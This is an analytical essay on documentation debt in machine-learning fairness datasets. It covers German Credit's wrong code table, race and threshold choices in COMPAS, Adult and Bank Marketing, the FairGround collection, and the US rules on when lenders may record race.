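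The dataset's page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), has a table explaining the codes used in most of the file's columns. The ninth column, "Personal status and sex", combines sex and marital status in five codes, A91 to A95. According to the table, each code covers only men or only women, so a researcher can apparently derive each applicant's sex from the column with one line of programming.

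WU Vienna's *Description of the German credit dataset* reproduces the text of the original description file. It names Hofmann as the source and defines every code, so it looks complete as a code table, but it doesn't name the bank, give the years of the loans or explain how the information was recorded. The entry for one loan purpose reads "(vacation - does not exist?)", which suggests the file's author was unsure of the codes.

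### What the codes meant

In 2019 Ulrike Grömping of the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin published a report correcting the table. That November the UCI Machine Learning Repository added a corrected version of the data, described in *South German Credit* (2019). The corrections rely on another copy of the data from LMU Munich and several other sources in German.

Single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced, so the new entry states that sex "cannot be recovered" from the column. No code lists widowed women, so nobody knows how the bank classified them.

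| Code | Meaning in the 1994 table | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Good loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A91) | divorced or separated man | divorced or separated man | 50 | 30 |
| 2 (A92) | divorced, separated or married woman | divorced, separated or married woman, or single man | 310 | 201 |
| 3 (A93) | single man | married or widowed man | 548 | 402 |
| 4 (A94) | married or widowed man | single woman | 92 | 67 |
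| A95 | single woman | no such code | 0 | 0 |

The counts of good loans can be calculated from Universität Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German supplement to a statistics textbook that gives each code's percentage among good and bad loans. Multiplying these percentages by the 700 good and 300 bad loans gives whole numbers, apart from rounding, and the totals match the shares that Fabris and colleagues report for the four codes.

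The 1994 table gives a fully correct meaning for only one code, the one for divorced and separated men. All 92 borrowers who are certainly women appear in it as men.

The two tables list the same five descriptions in the same order, but the German table numbers them 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and the 1994 table numbers them 1 to 5. Someone apparently had the descriptions without the numbers and numbered them by counting. That would also explain the wrong codes for checking accounts, savings, housing and loan purpose. It doesn't explain the column for foreign workers, where the 1994 table swaps "yes" and "no". According to that table, the bank lent to 963 foreign workers and 37 other people, when the real numbers are the reverse.

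According to a note from Universität Hamburg, the numbers are points based on the judgment of experienced loan officers, which may explain why single men and married women share one. Most columns fit this description, with more points for the answer a lender would prefer. Owning a home earns 3 points and renting earns 2, while a foreign worker gets 1 point and anyone else gets 2. Loan purpose is an exception, since a vacation has a higher number than repairs, and that column may just be a list.

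If the note is right about the ninth column, single men and married women share a code because loan officers considered them equally good risks. The officers would have rated single women highest and divorced men lowest, and the bank would have kept only the resulting points. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the column would then measure a different construct from the one researchers have used it for. It would record what loan officers in the 1970s thought of a person's sex and marital status together, which the 1994 table presents as a fact about the borrower.

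### How large is the gap between men and women?

Under the 1994 table, 201 of 310 women (64.8%) have good loans, compared with 499 of 690 men (72.3%). This gap of 7.5 percentage points is in the outcome labels, not in any model's decisions. Fairness researchers often start from this gap because a model trained on the labels is likely to reproduce it.

The simplest correction is to leave out the 310 people with the shared code. Of the 598 men who remain, 432 (72.2%) have good loans, compared with 67 of the 92 women (72.8%), so the women are now slightly ahead. But all of these women are single and all of these men are or have been married, so the comparison mixes up sex with marital status. With only 92 women, chance could also easily move the result by several points.

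Leaving out these 310 people also hides how little the file records about their sex. Any of them could be a man or a woman, and 201 have good loans while 109 have bad ones. The gap is most favorable to men if all 201 people with good loans are men and all 109 with bad loans are women, because this raises the men's rate of good loans and lowers the women's as far as possible. The reverse assignment is most favorable to women.

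| Who is a woman | Men with good loans | Women with good loans | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 1994 table | 499 of 690 (72.3%) | 201 of 310 (64.8%) | +7.5 points |
| Only people whose sex is certain | 432 of 598 (72.2%) | 67 of 92 (72.8%) | −0.6 points |
| Bad borrowers with the shared code are women, good ones are men | 633 of 799 (79.2%) | 67 of 201 (33.3%) | +45.9 points |
| Good borrowers with the shared code are women, bad ones are men | 432 of 707 (61.1%) | 268 of 293 (91.5%) | −30.4 points |

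Both extremes are implausible, but the file is consistent with both and with anything between them, so the data don't even show which sex repaid more often.

Universität Hamburg's German table gives separate percentages for the two groups that share code 2 in the file. These work out to 106 women, 72 with good loans, and 204 single men, 129 with good loans. In the full dataset, 139 of 198 women (70.2%) and 561 of 802 men (70.0%) had good loans. If these figures are right, women did better by a quarter of a point, and the 7.5-point gap came almost entirely from the false code table.

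The figures are probably right, since they add up to exactly 300 bad and 700 good loans. Whoever calculated them must have had records in which the two groups were still separate. But nobody can check them against the file researchers use, and the widows are missing from this table too.

These totals aren't enough to test a model for fairness either, because testing requires knowing which individual borrowers are women. Suppose a model approves about 80% of good borrowers whatever their code: 346 of the 432 men whose sex is certain, 54 of the 67 single women and 161 of the 201 people with the shared code. We know that 72 of those 201 are women, but not which 72, so the model could have approved anywhere from 32 to all 72 of them. The equal opportunity difference, men minus women, therefore lies between +0.23 and −0.13.

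The sampling also distorts the gap. Suppose only one in 20 of the bank's loans went bad, and whoever drew the sample picked bad loans without regard to sex. Reweighting the sample to match that rate would shrink the gap under the 1994 table from 7.5 points to about 1.8, without correcting any codes.

The error in the foreign-worker column is simpler because the two codes were only swapped. Fabris and colleagues write that this error luckily doesn't affect numerical results, apart from analyses that try to explain a model or explore the data. A model's accuracy is the same whichever way round the labels are, but a gap between groups changes direction. In the corrected table, 33 of the 37 foreign workers have good loans (89.2%), compared with 667 of the other 963 borrowers (69.3%). An analyst using the 1994 table would find the same difference of about 20 points but conclude that foreign workers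 repaid less often. A rate based on 37 foreign workers is unreliable in any case, but the analyst would think there were 963 of them.

### After the correction

The corrected data went online in November 2019. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex from German Credit as a protected attribute, though some of these researchers may have finished their experiments before the correction appeared. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset reported extracting sex or gender. The articles they surveyed go back to 2014, so some of these researchers could not have known about the correction.

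Later work doesn't have that excuse. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, November 2025) presents software for comparing methods that change a dataset before training to make it fairer. It mentions gender and age as the usual sensitive attributes in German Credit but doesn't state beside its results which one was used. The reported difference in the rate of good loans, −0.075, and the ratio, 0.897, match the sex column, where the rates for the two groups are 201 of 310 and 499 of 690. Dividing the borrowers at age 25 would have given a difference of about −0.149. The software builds on AIF360, an older fairness toolkit, which may be where the sex column came from.

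This error can affect reweighing, one of the methods that Oldfield and colleagues test. Reweighing gives every record a weight so that good loans become equally common in both groups. For supposed women, the weights are about 1.08 for good loans and 0.85 for bad ones. For supposed men, they are about 0.97 for good loans and 1.08 for bad ones. They report that the difference between the groups falls from −0.075 to zero, which they describe as an improvement in fairness.

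Applying the same weights to the totals from the German table gives a weighted share of good loans of 71.8% for actual women and 69.6% for actual men. A method that seems to remove the gap completely would have widened it from a quarter of a point to 2.2 points, and the widening would not be visible in the output. The new gap is still small, and the paper's purpose was to demonstrate software, not to study German lending.

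The error also appears in copies of the data. A version uploaded in March 2022 to OpenML (2022), a site for sharing datasets, has a column called "Sex" with the values male and female. The person who wrote its description says they left out several columns that seemed unimportant or had obscure descriptions, and they don't list marital status. A researcher who starts from this copy can't see that sex was ever part of a combined code, so they have no reason to look for a correction.

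The correction reached some users of the statistics language R. The help page for the rchallenge package, *German Credit Data*, describes a version of the data corrected as Grömping proposed. Another R help page, *South German Credit Data*, uses a 2020 update of the corrected entry. A third package, gamclass, cites Grömping's report and repeats the corrected entry's summary, but lists codes in the old style, such as A201 and A202, without their meanings. A user who wanted to know what A201 meant would probably search for it and find the 1994 table.

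That table is still easy to find. In August 2026 the repository's original entry still had the false codes and no notice of the correction. The new entry has a link to the old one and a warning about its "severe errors", but a link from the old entry to the new one would have been more useful, because people using the old version are the ones who need the correction.

### Documentation debt

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the later problems caused by putting speed before quality. Fabris and colleagues apply the idea to dataset documentation across a research field, and German Credit is one of their main examples.

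Their survey covered seven large conferences and a series of workshops, and selected articles with words such as "fair", "bias" and "discrimination" in the title. This gave 558 articles, which used 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article. The most used were Adult, which contains American census records (118 articles), COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants in Florida (81), and German Credit (35). They wrote a short description of every dataset, with corrections from 79 curators and other people who knew the data, and full datasheets for these three.

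Fabris and colleagues attribute documentation debt to opacity (poor documentation) and sparsity (information that doesn't reach its users), and German Credit has suffered from both. Its 1994 documentation was opaque because it omitted the bank, the dates and the oversampling. The information was also sparse. The correct code table has been in print since at least 1996, in the German textbook from which Universität Hamburg takes its descriptions, but for more than two decades it didn't reach researchers working from the English table.

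The 1994 table had an entry for every code, so "opacity" isn't quite the right word for the sex codes. A researcher who finds a column unexplained knows that something is missing and may ask about it, but nobody reading this table had a reason to. The table would have passed a checklist that only tests whether each question has an answer.

Better documentation can correct false answers and fill in missing ones, but it doesn't fix sparsity. In their own datasheet for German Credit, Fabris and colleagues explain the shared code, give the percentage of borrowers under each one, answer "yes" to the question about an erratum, and advise fairness researchers not to use sex. They also admit to guesswork, with answers such as "likely no" and "unknown" on matters that only the bank could settle. But the datasheet is in the last appendix of a very long survey article, and someone downloading the data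 from the 1994 entry won't see it. Oldfield and colleagues published their results three years after the survey.

That datasheet has its own problems. The answer on subpopulations first states that the dataset identifies people by age and sex, and only then explains that sex can't be retrieved. Neither that answer nor the one on sensitive data mentions the foreign worker column, which is the closest to national origin. Bad loans are coded 2 in one table and 0 in another. These slips aren't serious for a careful reader, but they are the same kind of mistake that caused the trouble in 1994.

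### The case for having written it down

German Credit would arguably have been better without a code table. Researchers would have had a column of unexplained numbers, and presumably few would have tried to derive sex from it.

I don't think the argument works, because a false statement can be checked if it is specific enough. The 1994 table gave A92 a specific meaning, so Grömping could compare it with the German sources and find the contradiction. The "Sex" column in the OpenML copy contains only the words "male" and "female", and a reader can't discover from them that the rule used to assign them was wrong. Simson and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who report in their papers that they extracted sex at least give readers a chance to notice the mistake.

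This defense has limits. The check took 25 years, and it depended on a second table that happened to survive in another language. Many datasets have no such second source, and a wrong code in one of them might never be corrected.

A datasheet might have shortened the wait, mainly through question 17, on how the records divide among subpopulations. The 1994 documentation gave the meanings of the codes but no counts. Anyone who counted the records would have found 548 single men and only 92 married or widowed men, among borrowers whose average age was over 35. They would also have had to report that a bank in southern Germany had lent to 963 foreign workers, 37 other people and no single women. They might not have noticed anything odd, but their readers could have questioned the numbers.

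## COMPAS, Adult and Bank Marketing: choices made by a dataset's users

Even when every code in a dataset is right, the researchers who download it have to decide which people to keep, which groups to compare and what to predict. They usually make these choices long after the creators have finished their documentation, so a datasheet can't record them. Researchers have handled three popular datasets, COMPAS, Adult and Bank Marketing, in so many ways that readers can learn little about what an experiment tested from the dataset's name alone.

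### What ProPublica assembled

COMPAS is the name of both a commercial product and a dataset about it. The product, made by a company then called Northpointe, estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated whether these estimates were biased by race. Its journalists built the dataset from records of people the product had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

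According to Fabris and colleagues, the county sheriff's office supplied the scores and jail records. ProPublica took prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections website and criminal records from the county clerk's website, matching the criminal records to people by name and date of birth. Some of the matches are wrong. The file also doesn't clearly show who was in jail before trial, which matters to anyone studying what would have happened if a judge had decided differently.

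ProPublica needed these records to check one company's scores, but most fairness researchers use them to train new models that predict who will reoffend. They differ on whether to include the original scores. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) leaves them out. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) keeps the score category column, so its models can learn from the scores ProPublica was investigating.

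The race column has six values: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. It treats Hispanic as a race, but the US census at the time asked about Hispanic origin separately, so a person could be both Black and Hispanic in the census but not in COMPAS. A researcher who removes the Hispanic defendants may be removing some people who would call themselves Black or white, and the file doesn't show how many.

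### Re-arrest and reoffending

The outcome column in the COMPAS data records whether a person was booked into jail for a new offense within two years of being scored. Someone who commits a crime and is never caught therefore counts as not having reoffended. In measurement terms, reoffending is the construct and re-arrest is its operationalization. How much the two differ depends on policing.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend. The police patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, so they catch 400 of its reoffenders but only 200 of group B's. They never arrest an innocent person. A model flags 75% of the people who are re-arrested and 20% of everyone else, including the reoffenders who get away.

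| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among those re-arrested | 300 of 400 | 150 of 200 |
| Flagged among reoffenders not caught | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| Flagged among those who did not reoffend | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| True positive rate on the recorded label | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate on actual reoffending | 64% | 42% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Measured against the recorded label, it is 75% in both groups, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. Among people who actually reoffended, it is 64% in group A (320 of 500) and 42% in group B (210 of 500). A reoffender in group A, the heavily policed group, is therefore 22 percentage points more likely to be flagged than one in group B, and nothing in the dataset shows this difference.

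An analyst can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose another model works equally well for both groups, flagging 75% of all reoffenders, caught or not, and 20% of everyone else. Among people with no re-arrest on record, it flags 175 of 600 in group A (29%) and 325 of 800 in group B (41%). The analyst would conclude that the model raises more false alarms about group B, but the rates differ because the police missed more reoffenders in that group and the model flagged most of them.

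These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Broward County. But Fabris and colleagues cite research showing that re-arrest depends on policing practices that vary from place to place, so the error is unlikely to be the same for every group. They warn that an algorithm with equal true positive rates on COMPAS may be fair only according to the recorded data.

A datasheet can state that the column records re-arrest, which would help a careful reader, but researchers may still describe it as something else. *Comparative Separation* (2026) describes the labels as "ground truth" on whether a defendant reoffended. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, likewise describe the task as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

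### Attributes that nobody tests

Simson and colleagues, whose survey also covered German Credit, examined 142 papers that used 36 datasets in all. They counted each paper's use of a dataset as one experiment, for a total of 280.

They first compared the attributes that the law protects with those that researchers test. All eight of the human rights documents and bodies of law they reviewed protect religion or creed, but none of the 36 datasets had a column for religion, belief or opinion. Three had a column on disability or health, but no experiment used one as a sensitive attribute. Columns on wealth or social class were more common, but researchers seldom used them that way either, partly because wealth is often what the model predicts or an ordinary input to it.

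Privacy law explains part of this, since the EU restricts the use of data on religion and health, but Simson and colleagues doubt that it explains everything. They also argue that tests by race don't adequately cover religion, even if the two often go together, because religious and ethnic discrimination can compound each other and the US government classifies people from the Middle East and North Africa as white. A test using those racial categories could therefore miss discrimination against many Muslims.

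They checked fairness papers from two conferences in 2023 to see whether things had changed. They found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but still none on religion.

### Eight ways of processing race

COMPAS includes race, but most researchers use only part of the column. Of the 69 papers in the survey that used the dataset, 59 gave enough information for Simson and colleagues to work out how each had handled race.

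| What the researchers did with the six race categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all the data as it was | 1 |
| Gave too little information to tell | 10 |

Within these categories they found eight procedures, and 53 of the 59 papers ended up with only two groups. Asian and Native American defendants remained separate groups only in the one paper that kept everything. Few papers described their choice, and fewer gave a reason for it.

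The choice of which racial groups to keep affects the result even when the model stays the same. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prepared two-year COMPAS file contains 6,172 people. Of these, 5,278 are African-American or Caucasian, so a researcher who keeps only those two groups discards 894 people, about one in seven. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the remaining people are 60% African-American and 40% Caucasian.

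Suppose a model flags 60% of African-American defendants, 35% of Caucasian defendants and 30% of everyone else. With groups of these sizes, three common ways of processing race give three different gaps in flag rates.

| Comparison | First group flagged | Second group flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and Caucasian, others dropped | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Non-Caucasian and Caucasian | 53% | 35% | 18 points |
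| African-American and everyone else | 60% | 34% | 26 points |

A paper could report any of these as the racial gap on COMPAS. A fairness method that reduces the gap to 18 points under the first comparison would only match the gap another researcher gets by merging the groups differently.

One reason to drop small groups is that their error rates are imprecise. Simson and colleagues accept this but would rather researchers report the uncertainty than leave those people out. That seems right for a test of a system that somebody will use. The case for keeping small groups is weaker in a paper that only demonstrates a new algorithm, although its readers still need to know whether the algorithm can handle more than two groups.

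Sakata and Fukuchi divide the COMPAS defendants into Caucasian and non-Caucasian because their method needs a sensitive attribute with exactly two values. They explain that extending the method to more groups would take substantial work, because the most accurate fair model would no longer have a simple form. Better documentation of COMPAS would not have changed the two categories, since they come from the mathematics of the method.

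### The same practice in 2026

The survey covered papers up to 2021, but researchers still reduce race to two groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, *Where to Intervene?* and *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the same two groups in the AIF360 toolkit's version of the data. *Comparative Separation* merges everyone who isn't Caucasian into "Other". *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) uses a single comparison group for African-Americans.

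These papers are too few to show how common the practice is now, but they show that researchers still use the name COMPAS for different sets of records. *Where to Intervene?* has 5,050 records after dropping everyone outside the two groups and everyone with a missing value, while *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* has 5,278 for the same two groups. *Comparative Separation* has 7,214, and *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) has 11,750.

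Researchers reduce age in the same way as race. *Where to Intervene?* divides people into those aged 25 to 45 and everyone else, which puts a 20-year-old with a 60-year-old. Young people are generally re-arrested more often than older people, so a model could treat both younger and older people very differently from the middle group and still show only a small average gap between the two groups.

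*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that merging is avoidable. It keeps all six race categories, three age bands and two sexes, and tests every combination, up to 36 groups at the finest level. Its statistical test adapts to the size of each group. This is close to what Simson and colleagues had asked for, and it uses the same public file that other studies use.

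### Adult and the $50,000 threshold

In most respects Adult is better documented than COMPAS. Trained interviewers collected its data for a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994. Fabris and colleagues describe the attributes as self-reported, and the Bureau's documentation explains almost every column. One of the racial categories, "Asian Pacific Islander", is out of date, but readers can still find out what it meant.

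Adult's weak point is the outcome to be predicted. When Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker turned the survey into a machine learning dataset in 1996, they reduced income to whether each person earned more than $50,000. Fabris and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary and high, and doubt that predicting income from facts such as age and education is of much use to society.

A threshold like this can determine how unfair a model appears. Suppose the table gives the true shares of men and women who earn more than a given amount, and a model predicts perfectly who does.

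| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Difference | Women's share divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 0.64 |
| $50,000 | 30% | 11% | 19 points | 0.37 |
| $80,000 | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 0.20 |

Raising the threshold makes the model look fairer if the researcher subtracts the two rates and less fair if the researcher divides them, even though the model makes no mistakes and nobody's income changes.

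*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) uses real incomes to test how much the income threshold matters. The 1996 file doesn't contain them, so Ding and colleagues reconstructed a larger version of Adult from census sources. They then varied the threshold and measured accuracy and the gaps between men and women, both for an ordinary model and after applying two fairness methods. Accuracy and fairness were both very sensitive to the threshold. A method shown to work on Adult, where the threshold is $50,000, may therefore not work at $30,000.

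The reconstruction also exposed an undocumented decision about groups. To match the old file exactly, Ding and colleagues had to code people born in Russia and Guyana as having an unknown country of birth. Adult's documentation mentions neither country, and they couldn't find out why. Many laws protect national origin, so this coding is a fairness assumption, even if it affects few people. They had asked Kohavi and Becker many questions, but after 25 years some of the answers may have been lost.

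### The replacement for Adult

*Retiring Adult* also introduces new datasets from US Census Bureau surveys, for tasks that include predicting income, employment and health coverage. Ding and colleagues wrote a datasheet for the datasets. They are much larger than Adult, and the full income dataset has more than 1.6 million records.

Fairlearn's *acs income*, a help page for a copy of the income data, explains that the copy gives each person's income in dollars, from $104 to $1,423,000, so that users can set their own threshold. The race column has nine codes, including one for people of two or more races and three for American Indians and Alaska Natives. None is for Hispanic people, so a person whom COMPAS would record as Hispanic might appear as "White alone" or "Some Other Race alone".

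Exact incomes are an improvement because researchers can report results at several thresholds, and readers can see whether the conclusion changes. But they also leave the choice of threshold, which is a fairness assumption, to the dataset's users instead of its creators. A datasheet cannot show whether a researcher tried several thresholds and reported only the most favorable result.

Researchers have started using Adult's replacement but still use Adult too. In the 2023 papers that Simson and colleagues checked, Adult appeared 13 times and its replacement 10 times. Naidu uses both. Sakata and Fukuchi still use Adult with the original threshold, almost five years after *Retiring Adult* was published.

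### Seven versions of Bank Marketing

Bank Marketing records phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell customers a term deposit, a savings account that holds money for a fixed period. The usual task is to predict who will subscribe. The dataset has attracted less scrutiny than COMPAS or Adult, and Simson and colleagues chose it to find out how much undocumented choices can change a result.

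For Bank Marketing, Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers and recorded only which version of the data the researchers used, which attribute they treated as sensitive, and how they divided it into groups. The original source offers four versions, and the researchers used two of them. Most treated age as sensitive, but others used job or marital status, and one paper used both age and job. The papers that used age split it into two groups in three different ways. One paper didn't include its age grouping, so Simson and colleagues assumed the most common one.

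The nine papers combined these choices in seven different ways. Seven is a minimum, because the survey did not cover other decisions, such as which columns to give the model.

Simson and colleagues then trained 13 models under each of the seven combinations and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. They ranked the models by fairness and by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance that is high when a model finds most of the customers who subscribe and picks few who don't. They call their fairness measure the equalized odds difference, but the formula in their appendix compares only true positive rates, which makes it the equal opportunity difference.

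To compare two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means knowing one ranking does not help predict the other.

For example, five models might rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under one combination of choices and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 under another. Two pairs of neighbors have swapped places, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the second ranking is instead 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, the second-best model becomes the worst and the fourth-best becomes the best. The squared differences then add up to 20, and the correlation is zero.

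Across the seven combinations, the average correlation was 0.747 for predictive performance and 0.04 for fairness. A researcher looking for the models that predict best would choose roughly the same ones under any combination, but would learn almost nothing about which are fairest from someone else's results on the same dataset if they came from a different combination. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second-least fair under another.

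The figure is low partly because it compares fairness across different attributes, and there is no particular reason to expect a model that treats age groups evenly to treat occupations evenly. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance, with an average spread of 0.10 against 0.20, and chance can more easily reorder models that differ only slightly. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, because demographic parity uses every customer in the test data, while the true positive rate uses only those who subscribed.

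A dataset's name is still not enough to identify an experiment. If fairness by age and fairness by job are different questions, a reader has to know which one a paper answered. Simson and colleagues also repeated the exercise with algorithms designed for fairness, and those rankings were unstable too.

### Documenting each use

Users of a dataset should document the choices they make. Simson and colleagues recommend that researchers state in every paper which version of a dataset they used and why, what they predicted, which columns they put into the model, which attributes they treated as protected and how they processed the data. They suggest putting the details in an appendix if space is short, and publishing the code, including the data preparation code.

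Many papers don't report basic choices about how they used a dataset. Among 262 experiments with a prediction task, 41 gave too little information to identify what the model predicted, and 23 gave too little to identify the protected attributes. For the input columns, 98 gave too little information and another 34 left the reader to guess. Code was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments.

Code records what happened to the data more exactly than a written description does. For example, "we use race as the sensitive attribute" could describe any of the eight ways of processing COMPAS, but a line of code that removes the Hispanic defendants rules some of them out. Code rarely explains why somebody removed them, so a paper needs both the code and an explanation, which often takes only a sentence.

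Datasheets already include a question about recommended training and test splits, so dataset creators could also recommend how to handle small groups or list comparisons that the data can't support. Users could still ignore this advice, but they would then have a reason to explain their choice.

### FairGround

*Bias Begins with Data* presents a more ambitious answer called FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that downloads and prepares them. Each dataset's description has 35 fields that people filled in and 27 that the software calculates. Programs can use these fields directly, so the description is less likely to become inconsistent with the steps that prepare the dataset.

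Several fields record the choices that differed between papers. They list the columns that contain sensitive attributes, the usual input columns, the outcome to predict, which of its values is good for the people affected, and any special processing. Different versions of a dataset have separate entries. COMPAS has three, with 6,172, 4,743 and 11,757 records, and Bank Marketing has four. The collection excludes an unofficial copy of COMPAS from Kaggle and two others, because it was unclear how they differed from ProPublica's data.

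FairGround has 136 scenarios, each pairing a dataset with a choice of sensitive attributes. *Bias Begins with Data* reports a test of seven fairness methods and an ordinary model on every scenario, repeated five times, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best, and many barely changed the results. This extends the finding on Bank Marketing by showing that the ranking of fairness methods also varies between datasets when the software prepares every dataset by the same rules.

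When a user doesn't choose how to handle groups, FairGround's defaults decide. Many fairness methods accept only two groups, so for experiments with those methods FairGround merges the groups into a majority and a minority by default. Three of its five creators had criticized merging a year earlier. FairGround records how many groups existed before the merger and lets users turn merging off, and its creators describe the settings as transparent starting points that may not suit every purpose. This is better than merging groups without saying so, but people tend to keep defaults. A paper that reports "FairGround default settings" would be easy to reproduce even if its authors had never thought about the groups.

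The labels "majority" and "minority" can also mislead. About 51% of the people in the main COMPAS file are African-American. If the software labels the largest group the majority, African-Americans are the majority and everyone else, including white defendants, is the minority. A reader who sees only the two labels would probably assume the reverse.

Machine-readable fields don't guarantee that the underlying codes are right. One of FairGround's ready-made scenarios uses the foreign-worker column from the original German Credit data, with its faulty code table. FairGround also includes the corrected version, but as a separate dataset, so a user has to know to choose it.

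Some of the fields require judgment, whatever the format. In Bank Marketing, someone has to decide whether subscribing to a term deposit is good for the customer, which depends on the interest rate and on whether the customer will need the money. In COMPAS, avoiding re-arrest is clearly the better outcome for the defendant, but marking it as desirable doesn't make re-arrest a measure of whether the person committed a crime. The result can still reflect the behavior of the police even if the researcher fills in every field correctly and publishes code that lets anyone reproduce it.

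## Lending and industry data in which race is not recorded

COMPAS and Adult have a race column that researchers can split or merge. American records of car loans and credit cards usually have none, so their creators can truthfully answer "no" to question 17, which asks whether the dataset identifies subpopulations. Readers then know not to look for a race column, but they still have no way to test for racial bias.

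Knowing why a dataset has no race column would help its users. A company that chose not to ask about race can start asking, unless the law forbids it, in which case its competitors probably don't have the data either. Question 10, on missing information, covers only what is missing from individual records, which a creator could reasonably take to mean blank cells and not a column that nobody created.

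### When an American lender may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. One section, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. A loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race can't deliberately hold it against them, but the lender also can't check whether its decisions put one race at a disadvantage.

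| Type of credit | May the lender ask about race? |
|---|---|
| Loans to buy or refinance the borrower's main home | It must ask, but applicants may refuse |
| Small-business loans from larger lenders | It must ask about the main owners, from 2028 |
| Most car loans, credit cards and other consumer credit | Only to test its own compliance, and applicants may refuse |

Even mortgage records, which do include race, don't all record it in the same way. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to note an applicant's race from appearance or surname, as far as possible, if the applicant declines to give it. This includes applications made by video call, but lenders don't have to follow up on blank answers in applications made by mail or on an ordinary online form. For each application, lenders can also choose between five broad racial categories and a more detailed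 list. The race column can therefore contain self-reports, guesses by staff and blanks, in two sets of categories, and a dataset creator who answered datasheet question 21 with "reported by applicants" would be wrong about some of the records.

In 2026, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which produces the public mortgage data that researchers use, exempts banks with assets of $59 million or less from reporting any mortgage data, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Adjusts HMDA Asset Exemption Threshold* (2026).

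### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The ban on asking about race is still in force, but federal agencies are losing interest in what the data would show. For decades, regulators used statistics to look for disparate impact, in which a policy that seems neutral harms one group more than another without a legitimate business reason. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Bank Regulator Stops Hunting for Unintentional Bias Under Trump* (2025) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a major bank regulator, had dropped it from fair-lending reviews within about two months of the order.

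The CFPB went further on April 22, 2026, with a rule declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule, summarized in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, took effect on July 21, 2026. Lenders will now face claims only where there is evidence of intent, such as emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. The CFPB expects the rule to lower lenders' costs but has no data to quantify the savings, and it accepts that some consumers may have less legal protection or more trouble getting credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

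The rule also removes one of the few reasons a lender had to ask about race. Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise restricted information to decide who is eligible for special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Since these programs can no longer select people by race or sex, the exception presumably no longer lets lenders ask about either.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. Two of the four are fair-lending consultancies, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026), so they also have a commercial interest in such testing. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit on October 29, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association. Lenders still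 have a reason to measure gaps, because some states apply their own disparate-impact laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) warns lenders operating in several states that much of the legal risk has moved to the state level.

A separate CFPB rule of May 1, 2026, narrows the data on small-business loans. Lenders will have to collect the race of a business's main owners from January 1, 2028, and report it from 2029, but only in broad categories. The rule drops the requirement to report the price of the loan and the reasons for a refusal, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Analysts will be able to compare approval rates by race, but they won't be able to check whether Black owners pay more for the same loan.

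### Estimating race from a surname and an address

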